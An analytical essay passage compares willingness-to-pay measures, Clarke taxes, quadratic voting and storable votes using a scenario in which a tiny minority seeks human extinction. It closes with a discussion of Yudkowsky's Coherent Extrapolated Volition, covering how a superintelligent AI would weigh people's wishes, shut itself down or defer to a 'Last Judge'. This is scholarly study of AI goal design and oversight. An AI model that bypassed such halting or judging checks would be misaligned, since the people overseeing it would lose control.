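Economists usually avoid infinite costs by asking people about a risk of death. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* describes the method with a long tunnel whose construction puts *n* people at risk. If each faces an extra risk ε of dying and would accept an amount *A* for it, then

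value of one life = *A* ÷ ε

cost of the expected deaths = *n* × ε × (*A* ÷ ε) = *n* × *A*

For example, if 10,000 people would each accept $1,000 to bear a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the analyst expects one death and values it at $10 million.

Broome thought this method exploited people's ignorance of who would die. Suppose a computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. Everyone will accept a modest payment while the box stays closed, but if someone opened it, no finite payment would satisfy the people named, and the project would fail. The method can also favour a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. Jones-Lee (1979) disputed Broome's paper in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*, and analysts went on using the method.

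Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, gave another reason to distrust this method. A risk twice as large is twice as bad, but people want more than twice as much money to accept it, because they are less likely to live to spend the money.

The minority might therefore try to buy a chance of E. The strongest objection Broome raises doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on knowing that somebody will die. A death is nearly certain in a tunnel project, but a small risk of extinction falls on everyone together, so most likely nobody will die.

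But the chance would be expensive. Suppose each majority member would accept $100 for a one-in-100,000 risk of a sudden ending, which puts the value of a life at $10 million. The minority would owe $99.9 million, or nearly all it has if its members own $100,000 each. Humanity would almost certainly survive, and the minority would have almost no money left.

Broome suggested that people may not distinguish a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from no chance, and so would ask for no compensation. A policy that killed five random people in a country of fifty million would then be counted as costing nothing. A one-in-ten-million risk of extinction would also be counted as costing nothing, but after about seven million such risks, the chance that humanity had ended would pass 50%.

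### Paying people to stop having children

If births stop, nobody dies early, and people can spend their compensation over the rest of their lives. A majority member might well name a finite price. E passes if

1,000 × what a minority member would pay > 999,000 × what a majority member would accept

So each minority member has to offer 999 times what a majority member would accept. If minority members have $100,000 each, they can offer each majority member about $100, and few people would give up the prospect of children and grandchildren for that.

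A very rich supporter could offer more, at least in a small community. In October 2026, Burleigh calculated in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* that Musk could give everyone on Earth $90 and still have $298 billion. Ninety dollars wouldn't persuade many people either. But $902 billion split among a community of a million is about $902,000 each, and a good number of people who weren't planning to have children anyway would take it.

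Among the 999,000, though, there would almost certainly be someone who would refuse any amount. If even one person truthfully says so, the total is infinite and E fails. An analyst could avoid that result by discarding the infinite answers or capping them. If she capped them, E's success would depend on the cap she chose.

People can also overstate the compensation they would need, because willingness to accept, unlike willingness to pay, isn't limited by a person's wealth. Someone who asks for ten times her true price risks only losing the deal. The test also leaves out people who would have been born later, although some versions of utilitarianism count them.

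### Who has to buy from whom

The two measures give such different results because they make different assumptions about who holds the right to decide. If the majority has a right to see humanity continue, the minority must buy that right, so what matters is how much the majority would accept for it. If the minority has a right to end humanity, the majority must pay it not to. An auction in which both sides bid assumes that neither side holds the right at the start.

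| Who holds the right | Minority's amount | Majority's amount |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | Most they would pay for E | Most they would pay to prevent E |
| The majority | Most they would pay for E | Least they would accept to put up with E |
| The minority | Least they would accept to give up E | Most they would pay to prevent E |

In the last row, if everyone owns $100,000, the majority can raise $99.9 billion, or $99.9 million for each member of the minority. A malicious person might accept that and give up on extinction. Someone convinced that E would prevent endless suffering might refuse any sum, and her refusal alone would be enough for E to go ahead. The offer would also attract people who had never wanted humanity to end but would say they did for $99.9 million.

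If both groups include someone who wouldn't give way for any amount of money, whichever group holds the right always wins. The sums offered then make no difference, and the decision depends on the moral question of whether anyone may end humanity without everyone's consent.

Analysts often blur the distinction between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to go without it. The EPA calls both "willingness to pay." *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* notes that researchers mostly ask what people would pay, even where existing property rights make it more appropriate to ask what they would accept. This hardly matters when the two amounts are close, but economic theory predicts a wider gap for things with few substitutes, so the gap should be wide for humanity, which has none.

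### A tax on changing the outcome

People have reason to answer falsely when asked what they would pay. They can name any sum if nobody collects the money, and if they must pay what they name, they will understate it and hope that others pay enough. In the 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently found similar taxes that remove both temptations. Neither knew that William Vickrey had described the underlying idea in 1961. Gibbard's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such taxes, because it covers only schemes without payments.

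Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain the method with three voters. Two of them want option A and would pay $30 and $40 for it. The other wants option B and would pay $60. A wins by $70 to $60. To work out the taxes, leave out one voter at a time:

1. Without the $30 voter, B would win by $60 to $40. She changed the result at a net cost of $20 to the other two, so she pays $20.
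2. Without the $60 voter, A would win anyway. He pays nothing.
3. Without the $40 voter, B would win by $60 to $30. She pays $30.

A person is pivotal if her report changes which option wins, and only pivotal people pay. To apply this to E, write each report as a positive number if the person wants E and a negative one if she opposes it. Let *S* be the sum of all reports and *S*₋ᵢ the sum without person *i*. E wins if *S* is positive, and

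tax on person *i* = |*S*₋ᵢ| if *S* and *S*₋ᵢ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

Each person does best by reporting honestly. Suppose a member of the minority values E over C by *v*, and everyone else's reports favor C over E by a total of *L*. She can let C happen and pay nothing, or get E and pay *L*. Her report determines which of these she gets, but it doesn't change the price. She gains from buying E only if *v* is greater than *L*, and reporting *v* gets her E in exactly those cases. If she reports more than *v*, she might pay more for E than it is worth to her, and if she reports less, she might miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth.

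The tax money must not go back to the voters, because a share of it would give them a reason to misreport. Tideman and Tullock would waste it or give it to outsiders. They thought little would be lost, and estimated that if Americans voted this way on the size of the federal budget, the taxes would total about $2,000.

The losers get no compensation. Tideman and Tullock admit that a community could use the method to demolish someone's house for a park if others valued the park more than the owner valued the house. They expect people to want constitutional limits on such proposals. A constitutional ban on proposing E would protect the majority, but that protection would not come from the tax.

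In the standing example, let one unit be the amount a majority member would pay to prevent E, and suppose everyone's stake is 1. The reports are then 999,000 against E and 1,000 for it. A minority member who wants to turn the result on her own has 999 allies, so she faces a margin of

999,000 − 999 = 998,001

She can get E by reporting any value above 998,001 units, but she then owes 998,001 units, or about $99.8 million if a unit is $100. Under the raw sum, she could have made the same false report without paying anything.

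### A thousand people who agree to lie

The tax fails when people exaggerate together. If all 1,000 minority members report 2,000 units each, E has 2,000,000 units against 999,000. Without any one member, E would still have 1,998,000, so no one is pivotal and E wins without anyone paying the tax.

They don't all have to take part. The table shows how much each liar must report for E to win without any tax, if the rest of the minority honestly reports 1.

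| Minority members who lie | Each must report more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 998,002 |
| 10 | 110,890 |
| 100 | about 10,082 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two people are enough if the community accepts reports of any size. In a draft on a rival voting scheme, the economist Weyl also criticises the mechanism for being so sensitive to as few as two people.

Green and Laffont (1979) prove in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that no change to the tax can fix this. Any rule that picks the option with the larger total and makes honesty best for each individual must be a version of Groves's mechanism. Under every version, some group can gain by misreporting together, even if the designer only wants to guard against groups of one particular size.

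They also point out that lying together is risky. Suppose three people vote on a project that is worth −3 to one of them and +1 to each of the others. If all three report honestly, it fails. If the two supporters both report +3, it passes and neither pays. But if the opponent reports −5, each supporter's report changes the outcome, so each owes 2, which is more than the project is worth to her.

The same could happen to the minority. If the majority's reports came to 1,999,000 instead of 999,000, 1,000 people reporting 2,000 each would still get E, but each liar would be pivotal and owe 1,000 units. They can reduce this risk by exaggerating more, which widens their margin. A big group can also succeed when some members don't exaggerate. Against the original 999,000, 499 of the 1,000 could back out and report 1, and the rest would still get E without paying.

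Green and Laffont argue that coalitions are nevertheless unlikely to cause much trouble in a large population. As the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any small coalition can gain more than a fixed amount per member. Their introduction defines "small" as fewer members than the square root of the population, and their conclusion defines it as fewer than the sixth root. For a million people, these limits are 1,000 and 10, so a minority of 1,000 is too large to count as small under either definition.

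Green and Laffont's model also assumes that supporters and opponents are about evenly balanced, and that the coalition is unsure what everyone else will report. The minority here knows that almost everyone is against it, and can guess roughly how large a lie it needs. In the model, the best lie for each member of a coalition is approximately the number of members times their average true stake. For 1,000 people with a true stake of 2, that is 2,000 each, which is enough to end humanity without any of them paying anything.

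For larger coalitions, they point instead to practical obstacles: members will be tempted to leave the lying to others, enforcement is expensive, and wildly exaggerated reports are easy to spot. The temptation to leave it to others seems weak here, since liars who succeed pay nothing. The point about spotting exaggeration is stronger, because a community could require people to prove that they own what they report. If each minority member had $100,000, the minority would then fail if each majority member honestly reported being willing to pay $101 to prevent E. But this remedy makes the result depend on wealth again, and two billionaires could still pass the check.

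Tideman and Tullock acknowledged the problem but suspected that their process was less vulnerable to coalitions than most voting methods. That may be true of close decisions, but in a lopsided one their process is much more vulnerable than majority voting, because 1,000 people can't outvote 999,000 however they coordinate.

The majority could lie as well. If each of its members reported 3, its total would be 2,997,000 units, more than the minority's 2,000,000. The minority could then raise its reports, and the two sides would again be competing to name larger numbers. But nobody in the majority has a reason to exaggerate alone, because the tax makes honest reporting the best choice for an individual.

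A little practical evidence comes from a college fraternity where Tideman once tried the method. According to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, a critical page from campaigners for another voting method, the method changed about 10% of decisions and raised the members' reported benefit by about 2.25%, but the taxes came to 3.04%. The page adds that some members may have colluded, and Tideman would have had no way to know.

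### Money after extinction

The argument for honesty assumes that money is worth the same whichever option wins. Green and Laffont make this assumption in their model, where a person's utility is her money plus the project's value to her. The assumption is close enough to true for roads and parks.

It is clearly false if the ending is sudden. Broome observed that money is worth nothing to the dead and less to someone who may soon die, but he was discussing individual deaths in a world that goes on. The argument that follows is an inference that extends his point to the end of humanity, which he does not do himself.

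If E happens at once, the bill of 998,001 units can't hurt the lone minority member, because she will never miss the money and nobody will be left to collect it. She can therefore report a million units on her own, even if her true stake is 2. Someone who only slightly prefers E to C has the same reason to exaggerate as someone who longs for E, so the reports give no information about *r*.

A majority member who tips the result towards C, by contrast, has to live with the tax afterwards, so she has a good reason to report honestly. If the ending is sudden, the tax therefore restrains only the people who want humanity to continue.

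The same asymmetry affects an honest auction. A minority member can bid everything she owns without losing anything she could use, while a majority member who wins still needs money to live on. If majority members held back half their wealth, the minority would need only about 500 times the average majority member's wealth to win, instead of 999 times. On the other hand, majority members could pledge their future earnings, which E's supporters won't have if E wins.

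Compensation fails for a similar reason. Broome's argument assumed that a victim can't leave money to anyone. Normally this is a simplification, since many people would accept a risk of death to provide for their children. But if humanity ended suddenly, it would be true, because there would be no heirs. Paying people in advance would hardly help. If everyone knew that humanity would end next month, shopkeepers would have little use for money, so even a million dollars might buy very little.

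A community could make the tax hurt by collecting it long before E takes place. If it collected the tax ten years ahead, a minority member would at least go without the money for ten years. It could also charge people for their reports whichever option wins. But if that charge rose with a person's own report, she would do better to understate her preference than to report it honestly.

If humanity ends gradually because births stop, money keeps much of its value for decades, so an enormous tax would leave a minority member worse off. The Clarke tax therefore deters a lone person from lying to stop births much better than from lying to have everyone killed, while willingness to accept gives the firmer protection against killing.

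Even then, money would gradually lose its value. Someone who is 80 when the youngest person alive is 60 may have a large pension but find nobody strong enough to lift her out of bed. Sensible people would therefore ask for more compensation. A rich supporter might also be unable to pay it, because share prices depend on companies' future earnings and would presumably fall as soon as a firm decision to stop births became public.

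## Voting with a budget: paying more for each extra vote

The Clarke tax charges only people who change the result, so a thousand people who lie together can end humanity without paying anything. Quadratic voting charges everyone for every vote they cast, and each additional vote costs more than the last. A person who buys *v* votes pays *v*² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The option with more votes wins.

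### Why the price is the square

A selfish voter keeps buying until the next bit of a vote costs more than it is worth to her. Let *u* be the most she would pay to get her way, and *p* the chance that one extra vote changes the result. An extra vote is then worth *p* × *u* to her. Once she has *v* votes, more of them cost her 2*v* each, because that is the rate at which *v*² grows. She stops when the two are equal:

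2*v* = *p* × *u*, so *v* = *p* × *u* ÷ 2

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, so the side with more at stake in total gets more votes. In the standing example, E wins if *r* is greater than 999, just as under the raw sum. But under this rule, a person who exaggerates how much she cares wastes her own money.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that no other kind of price has this property. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, people buy votes in proportion to their stake raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1), and this exponent is 1 only when *a* is 2. In the standing example, their formula gives a break-even *r* of 999ᵃ⁻¹.

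| Price of *v* votes | Votes are proportional to | E wins if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.1 | stake to the tenth power | about 2 |
| *v*^1.5 | stake squared | about 32 |
| *v*² | stake | 999 |
| *v*³ | square root of stake | 998,001 |

As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, the person with the largest stake decides the outcome. As the price rises more steeply with each extra vote, everyone buys about one vote, and the rule becomes a head count.

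### The voter who overturns the result alone

People don't all face the same *p*, though, because someone who buys enough votes can decide the outcome herself. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, work out what happens when all *N* voters take this into account. In their model, voters' stakes are independent draws from a known distribution, and each voter knows only her own.

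If the two sides' stakes balance on average, everyone buys votes roughly in proportion to their stake. If one side is stronger, as the majority is here, nearly everyone still buys in proportion, but each person buys only about 1/*N* of a vote, where *N* is the population size. The winning side's total therefore stays about the same however large the population is.

If the majority's total were very low, many people on the losing side would find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result. If it were so high that nobody could profitably overturn the result, extra votes would be almost useless and people would stop buying them. So the total settles where only the most extreme person on the losing side would pay to overturn the result. When a narrow margin is enough to win, the total is roughly the square root of the most she would pay. If she would pay $10,000, the majority's total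 is about 100 votes, and each of its 999,000 members spends about a millionth of a cent.

Occasionally someone that extreme turns up and buys enough votes to win. The chance is proportional to 1/*N*, so on the order of one in a million in a community of a million. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks towards zero as the population grows. They only conjecture a rate of 1/*N* for the evenly balanced case, but their 2018 paper gives that rate for large populations generally.

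A shrinking share is only partly reassuring, because the total at stake grows with the population. If the chance were exactly one in a million and *r* were 1, the community would lose 998,000 units with that probability, or about 1 unit on average. In a community ten times as large, the chance would be a tenth as big and the loss ten times as big, so the average loss would be the same. This is still far better than drawing one ballot at random, which loses 998 units on average. It would be an excellent result for a decision about a reservoir, but few people would want a rule that occasionally lets one determined person end humanity.

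### Pacts and fortunes

The model also assumes that people act separately. If *k* people share the purchase of *V* votes equally, together they pay

*k* × (*V* ÷ *k*)² = *V*² ÷ *k*

A lone minority member would have to spend $10,000 to match the majority's 100 votes. If all 1,000 members bought a tenth of a vote each, they would pay one cent each, or $10 altogether. For the same reason, anyone who can vote under several names can pay less for the same number of votes.

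The majority can respond even more cheaply, since it can spread its purchase over 999,000 people, but it would need to know about the pact. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, finds that collusion typically makes the rule less efficient, but only slightly in plausible cases. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes his results more cautiously, calling the rule somewhat robust against certain forms of collusion and fraud. But efficiency is an average, so a small chance of a catastrophe barely changes it.

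Selling votes favours the rich, just as adding up willingness to pay does, but the rising price limits how many votes a single large fortune can buy. The supporter of E with $902 billion might spend it all, since money would be useless to her after a sudden ending. She would get about 950,000 votes, which the rest of the community of a million could match by spending 90 cents each. In a plain auction they would need about $902,000 each. But if she could divide the fortune among 1,000 accomplices, they would get about 30 million votes, and everyone else would have to spend about $904 each to match them.

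The price doesn't correct for ordinary inequality, because people who value a dollar less still buy proportionally more votes. Lalley and Weyl therefore suggest that voters use "voice credits" instead of money. A community could give everyone the same number of credits to spend across many decisions.

### A hundred credits and twenty-five issues

Suppose everyone gets 100 credits to spend on 25 issues, one of which is whether humanity should end. A minority member puts all 100 on E, which buys her 10 votes. A majority member spreads her credits evenly, so she spends 4 on each issue and gets 2 votes. E loses:

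1,000 × 10 = 10,000 votes for, and 999,000 × 2 = 1,998,000 votes against

A minority member can cast at most 10 votes on any one issue, whether her *r* is 50 or 50,000. If there are *n* issues, someone who puts all her credits on one of them gets √*n* times as many votes on it as someone who spreads her credits evenly. If everyone in the majority votes and spreads their credits evenly, a minority of one in a thousand would need more than 998,001 issues to win by putting all its credits on one. A minority of one in a hundred would need more than 9,801, and one in ten more than 81.

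E has a much better chance if most of the majority stays away. Each minority member's 10 votes match those of five opponents with 2 votes each, so E wins if fewer than 5,000 of the 999,000 spend their 4 credits against it. The table compares this with an ordinary vote and with a budget of 100 credits at a flat price of one credit per vote.

| Rule | Minority member's votes on E | Majority member's votes on E | E wins if fewer than this many of the majority take part |
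|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per issue | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Quadratic price | 10 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Flat price | 100 | 4 | 25,000 |

Five thousand is only half a percent of the majority, so E would seem to have no chance. Yet a majority member has a good reason to spend nothing on E if she thinks it will lose anyway. Credits she spends there are credits she can't spend on a school or a tax where the result is close. To get the most from her budget, she should buy votes on each issue in proportion to

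(chance that an extra vote changes the result) × (her stake in the issue)

A voter might think extinction is a thousand times as important as any other issue, but believe an extra vote is a million times less likely to change the outcome on E than on any other issue. She should then buy a thousandth as many votes on E as on each other issue, or about 0.002 votes on E and 2.04 on each of the others. If all 999,000 opponents reasoned this way, they would cast about 2,040 votes against E, and the minority would win with its 10,000.

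They would all have been wrong about the odds. Anyone who foresaw this would know the result wasn't safe and would spend more, and just 1,001 opponents who spent their whole budgets on E could outvote the minority. People do foresee it in Lalley and Weyl's equilibrium, but real voters may not, and they can't learn from the mistake after a vote for extinction.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, point out that the core work on quadratic voting assumes that everyone votes. They argue that whatever makes people turn out may also affect how many votes they cast. This could help the majority, because many people vote for reasons unrelated to their chance of changing the result, as they note in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020). Someone who votes out of duty, or to make clear that she opposes the end of humanity, will vote even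 if the contest is lopsided, and one such person in 200 would be enough. But with a budget, she has to feel a duty to spend credits on E as well as to turn up.

The majority can protect itself with very few credits if everyone contributes. To match the minority's 10,000 votes, each majority member needs about a hundredth of a vote, which costs a ten-thousandth of a credit. Together they would spend about 100 credits, compared with the minority's 100,000. A community could deduct that amount automatically from anyone who hadn't opted out, but someone would then have to decide which proposals deserve such a default.

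### Storable votes

A simpler safeguard is to require everyone to cast one regular vote on every issue and let them concentrate only their extra votes, as in the economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes. Each person gets a stock of bonus votes, which she can use at any time and in any number. Each extra vote uses up one bonus vote, no matter how many she casts on the same decision.

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) begins with an example in which 55 citizens want three proposals to pass and 45 oppose all three. Passing the proposals is worth 3, 2 and 1 units to each of the 55, and defeating them is worth 1, 2 and 3 units to each of the 45. Majority voting passes all three, even though the smaller group has more at stake on the third, with a total of 135 units against 55. If the smaller group saves its votes for the third proposal, it may defeat it.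 The larger group has enough votes to prevent this, but only by giving up votes on the proposals it cares about more.

This works well when the majority feels mildly about the issue. The danger with E is that its opponents may seem indifferent only because they feel safe. Regular votes limit that danger. In the version with two proposals and two bonus votes, a majority more than three times as large as the minority always wins, because each minority member can cast at most three votes and each majority member casts at least one. By the same reasoning, the majority in the standing example is safe as long as each person has fewer than 998 bonus votes, even if no opponent of E uses any.

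### Rationing strong claims

Storable votes and credits penalize exaggeration in the same way. Someone who cares equally about all 25 issues can cast 2 votes on each, 50 in total. If she pretends to care only about E, she can cast only 10. She then loses four-fifths of her influence, unless an extra vote on E is much more likely to change the result than an extra vote on another issue.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) turn this idea into a general theorem in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In their simplest example, two people must choose between *a* and *b*, and each person values *b* over *a* by −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. They want the option with the larger total, but if they decide only once, anyone who feels 1 will claim to feel 2. Suppose instead that they face *K* such decisions, and each person must report each of the four values on exactly a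 quarter of them. A person who feels 1 about one decision and 2 about another then gains nothing by swapping the two reports, because she would rather win the decision she cares about more.

The ration sometimes forces people to lie, since nobody's true feelings will fall into exact quarters. With *K* decisions, the share affected is on the order of 1/√*K*, or roughly a tenth at 100 decisions and a hundredth at 10,000. The method needs no money and no comparison of one person's feelings with another's. With a safeguard that replaces suspicious patterns of reports, groups that lie together also gain less and less as *K* grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) found that one bound in the 2007 paper had to be looser, but confirmed that the share of lies approaches zero as *K* grows.

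The theorem requires many independent decisions of the same kind, with preferences that follow the same distribution each time. No community faces a long series of choices about human extinction. It could put E in a series with decisions about roads and schools, but people's rationed reports would then be weak evidence of how strongly they want E. With 100 decisions and 25 reports of 2, a person who only mildly wants E could report 2 on it and lose a report of 2 only on the least important of her other 25 causes. She would be hard to tell apart from someone who wants only E. The majority would still be safe, since no report can exceed 2 and E would lose by at least 999,000 to 2,000.

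### A decision with nothing after it

Rationing works because spending heavily on one decision leaves less for others. If E is the only decision, everyone puts all 100 credits on it, and it loses by 9,990,000 votes to 10,000. Casella and colleagues likewise note that a minority can never win under storable votes when there is only one decision. In that case, budgets protect the majority as well as an ordinary vote would, and take no more account of how strongly anyone feels.

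If E shares a ballot with other issues, its supporters give up influence over the other 24. But a sudden ending would make those results irrelevant, so the loss matters to them only if E fails. When E looks hopeless, they expect to bear nearly the full loss. If 1,000 people agree to act together and believe they have a 90% chance of winning, the influence they give up is worth only a tenth as much to them. Supporters therefore expect to lose less by exaggerating as their chance of success rises.

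Lalley and Weyl avoid this problem by assuming that there are many decisions, each small enough that voters still value the credits they keep for later. Jackson and Sonnenschein similarly note that when linked decisions are spread over time, the effective number of them depends on how much people care about the later ones. Someone who expects humanity to end soon has no reason to save credits for votes after that.

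If credits carry over from year to year, people who care about only one issue gain a further advantage. Suppose everyone receives 100 credits a year and a vote on E comes up after 50 years. A minority member who has saved everything has 5,000 credits, while a majority member who has spent her credits each year puts the usual 4 against E. At a flat price, E wins by 5,000,000 votes to 3,996,000 even though everybody takes part. Under the quadratic price, 5,000 credits buy only about 71 votes, so E loses by 1,998,000 to about 71,000. The majority could also win at the flat price if its members each spent that year's full 100 credits against E, but they would have to realise in time that this was necessary.

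A community could stop people from saving credits, but it can't make the contest equal for both sides. If E loses, its supporters can propose it again with a new budget, but the majority can't reverse a loss in a later vote.

### How often intense minorities won

Experiments suggest that these schemes help intense minorities, though every minority tested was far larger than one in a thousand. Casella and colleagues ran their experiments with students at three American universities. Most groups had a majority of three and a minority of two, and the two sides always wanted opposite outcomes. They voted on two proposals in a row. Each person had two bonus votes, and a computer gave each person a random stake between 1 and 100 in each proposal.

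The minority would never have won under majority voting. With storable votes, it won about 15% of the decisions when its two members had separate stakes, and 22% to 26% when they shared the same one. With separate stakes, the groups captured 10 percentage points less of the available benefit than they would have under majority voting, while with shared stakes they captured about 2 points more. Majority members spread their bonus votes more often than was optimal in theory. Always splitting them would have cost a majority member only 4% to 8% of her expected earnings, but in a vote on extinction the same mistake could lead to her death.

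*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of a single bonus vote by drawing many simulated electorates from real voters' survey responses. Minorities with particularly intense preferences won at least one contest in 15% to 30% of cases, and total welfare rose in 85% to 95% of those cases.

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked 647 Californians about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot. Each respondent divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them. Half then received one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified quadratic scheme and could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2. Neither scheme changed any of the four results. In 10,000 simulated electorates for each scheme, however, a minority won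 at least one proposition about 35% of the time with the bonus vote and 30% with the quadratic scheme.

Welfare rose on average under both schemes, but when the simulations used respondents' actual votes, total welfare fell in 28% of the electorates where a minority won under the bonus vote and in 36% of those where one won under the quadratic scheme. The most contested proposition, on immigration, split the two samples 129 to 125 and 136 to 130, so a small difference in intensity could reverse the result.

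Lalley and Weyl report that in laboratory tests of full quadratic voting, participants' votes were generally proportional to their stakes, with some noise, and the results came much closer to the best possible ones than majority voting did. They still advise against using it for high-stakes political decisions until there have been more experiments on a smaller scale.

In California, 40% of the respondents who used the quadratic scheme chose the single heavy vote, although the theory recommended it for only 24%. Casella and Sanchez found that the scheme worked better when they added a regular vote on every proposition. In the example with 25 issues, adding a regular vote on each issue would give the minority at most 11,000 votes for E, while the majority would cast at least 999,000 against it, even if its members thought the result was safe.

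## Bargaining and vetoes in proposals for a superintelligent AI's goal

Voters with a budget can hide what they want, misjudge the odds or abstain. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, might not need people to vote, because it could work out what each person wants, and how strongly, by studying their mind. People would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the AI would still need a rule for combining conflicting wishes.

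*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolating a volition means correcting such mistakes and allowing for moral argument and personal growth.

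The AI would act only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere, and would leave humanity's options open where those volitions are unpredictable. Ending humanity would permanently close every option, so it would be hard to justify while people were still undecided.

### Steering and blocking

Yudkowsky's scheme gives an agreement more weight when more people share it, feel it strongly and have settled reasons for it, and less weight when others actively disagree. He did not want a majority vote, and wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be offset by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. A muddled preference contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until she gets it. If influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, the 10% would need to feel six times as strongly as the 60%, and the minority in the standing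 example would need the usual *r* of 999.

But Yudkowsky also wanted opposition to count for more than support. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. He gave no exchange rate, so suppose for illustration that one unit of opposition offsets *k* units of support. E then wins if

1,000 × *r* > *k* × 999,000, which means *r* > 999 × *k*

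If *k* is 10, the break-even point rises to 9,990. The minority can also block the majority's plans more easily. If each majority member has a stake of 1 in settling another planet, the minority can block the settlement once *r* exceeds 999 ÷ *k*, or about 100.

E's supporters might try to claim the advantage by describing E as the prevention of future births. Yudkowsky's rule accounts for this, because preventing something requires more agreement when doing so rules out a wider range of futures. Preventing every future that has people in it rules out a very wide range.

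These protections are less firm than they look, because Yudkowsky changed his mind about them before he published the paper. He feared that if every change needed broad agreement, people might never improve on the programmers' first attempt. He came to see the rules about agreement as possible features of the world the AI would create, not necessarily of the procedure it would start from. A strong enough majority might therefore be able to rewrite the procedure itself.

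Yudkowsky also refused to include a bill of rights in the starting procedure, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He accepted that 80% of people might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. So nothing in the starting procedure forbids E. But the majority in the standing example could use its first decision to ban E permanently, and Yudkowsky guessed that people's extrapolated volitions would produce some bill of rights.

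### When humanity ends unless the AI acts

Giving opposition extra weight helps the majority as long as humanity survives when the AI does nothing. But suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless the AI deflects it. The majority opposes the impact and the minority opposes the deflection, so both groups are trying to prevent something.

The result depends on which group the AI treats as the opposition. If deflecting the asteroid counts as steering, and *k* is again 10, the minority blocks the rescue once *r* exceeds about 100. If the impact counts as the outcome to prevent, the minority needs an *r* above 9,990 to block the rescue. Yudkowsky's wording favours the majority here, since an impact is one narrow possibility and ruling it out takes little agreement. He also guessed that people's volitions would converge more readily when the need was more obvious.

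The case is harder if humanity is dying out because people have too few children. The AI could then save humanity only by bringing about something specific, such as more births, and many people in the majority might resent any pressure on their own families. The rescue could therefore fail even if very few people wanted humanity to end.

Yudkowsky expected that someone would sooner or later build a careless AI that killed everyone, so doing nothing would probably have been fatal. Yet his safety measures work by stopping the AI. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would suspend itself or shut down. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the planned outcome and answer only yes or no. Almost any judge would stop an AI that was about to end humanity. But if humanity needed the AI in order to survive,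 a judge who secretly wanted E could doom everyone by answering no. If the community in the standing example drew its judge at random, the chance of picking such a judge would be 0.1%.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, avoids much of the problem by having people first build a more limited AI to remove the immediate danger, and only later one that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition. The minority could not veto the rescue, because the limited AI would not be combining anyone's preferences. The builders would have to decide on the rescue themselves, although few people would object to stopping an asteroid.

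### Would the wish survive more thought?

The minority might also shrink once the AI extrapolated its members' volitions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

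Someone who wants humanity to end out of revenge might change in the same way if she would rather not be vengeful. Someone who wants it because she thinks terrible suffering is inevitable might stop wanting it if she learned that a superintelligent AI could prevent the suffering. Someone who wants it only in gloomy moments would probably turn out to have a muddled preference, which carries less weight.

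This may not happen with everyone. An antinatalist who thinks it wrong to create people without their consent may not have made any factual mistake that an AI could correct. More thought might make her view more consistent, and Yudkowsky gives extra weight to wishes backed by a settled philosophy. A malicious person who has no desire to be different might also stay malicious. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people were like this, but he took seriously the possibility that only 20% would care about being nice.

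Extrapolation could create a wish for extinction. A commenter on the Arbital page raises an objection by the philosopher David Sobel to theories that define a person's good by what an idealised version of her would advise. The idealised version might find her actual life so limited compared with its own that it recommended death. If many people's extrapolated selves judged ordinary human life this way, E would gain supporters. The commenter suggests giving the idealised version only knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time and resources, so that it would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless.

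Yudkowsky's own safeguard is to trust an extrapolated wish less the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now. As the explanation gets harder, reasons for doing something lose weight much faster than reasons for leaving something alone. His example is a prediction that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling everyone's life with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, an AI should not end humanity because of an argument that no living person could follow.

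### A parliament of delegates

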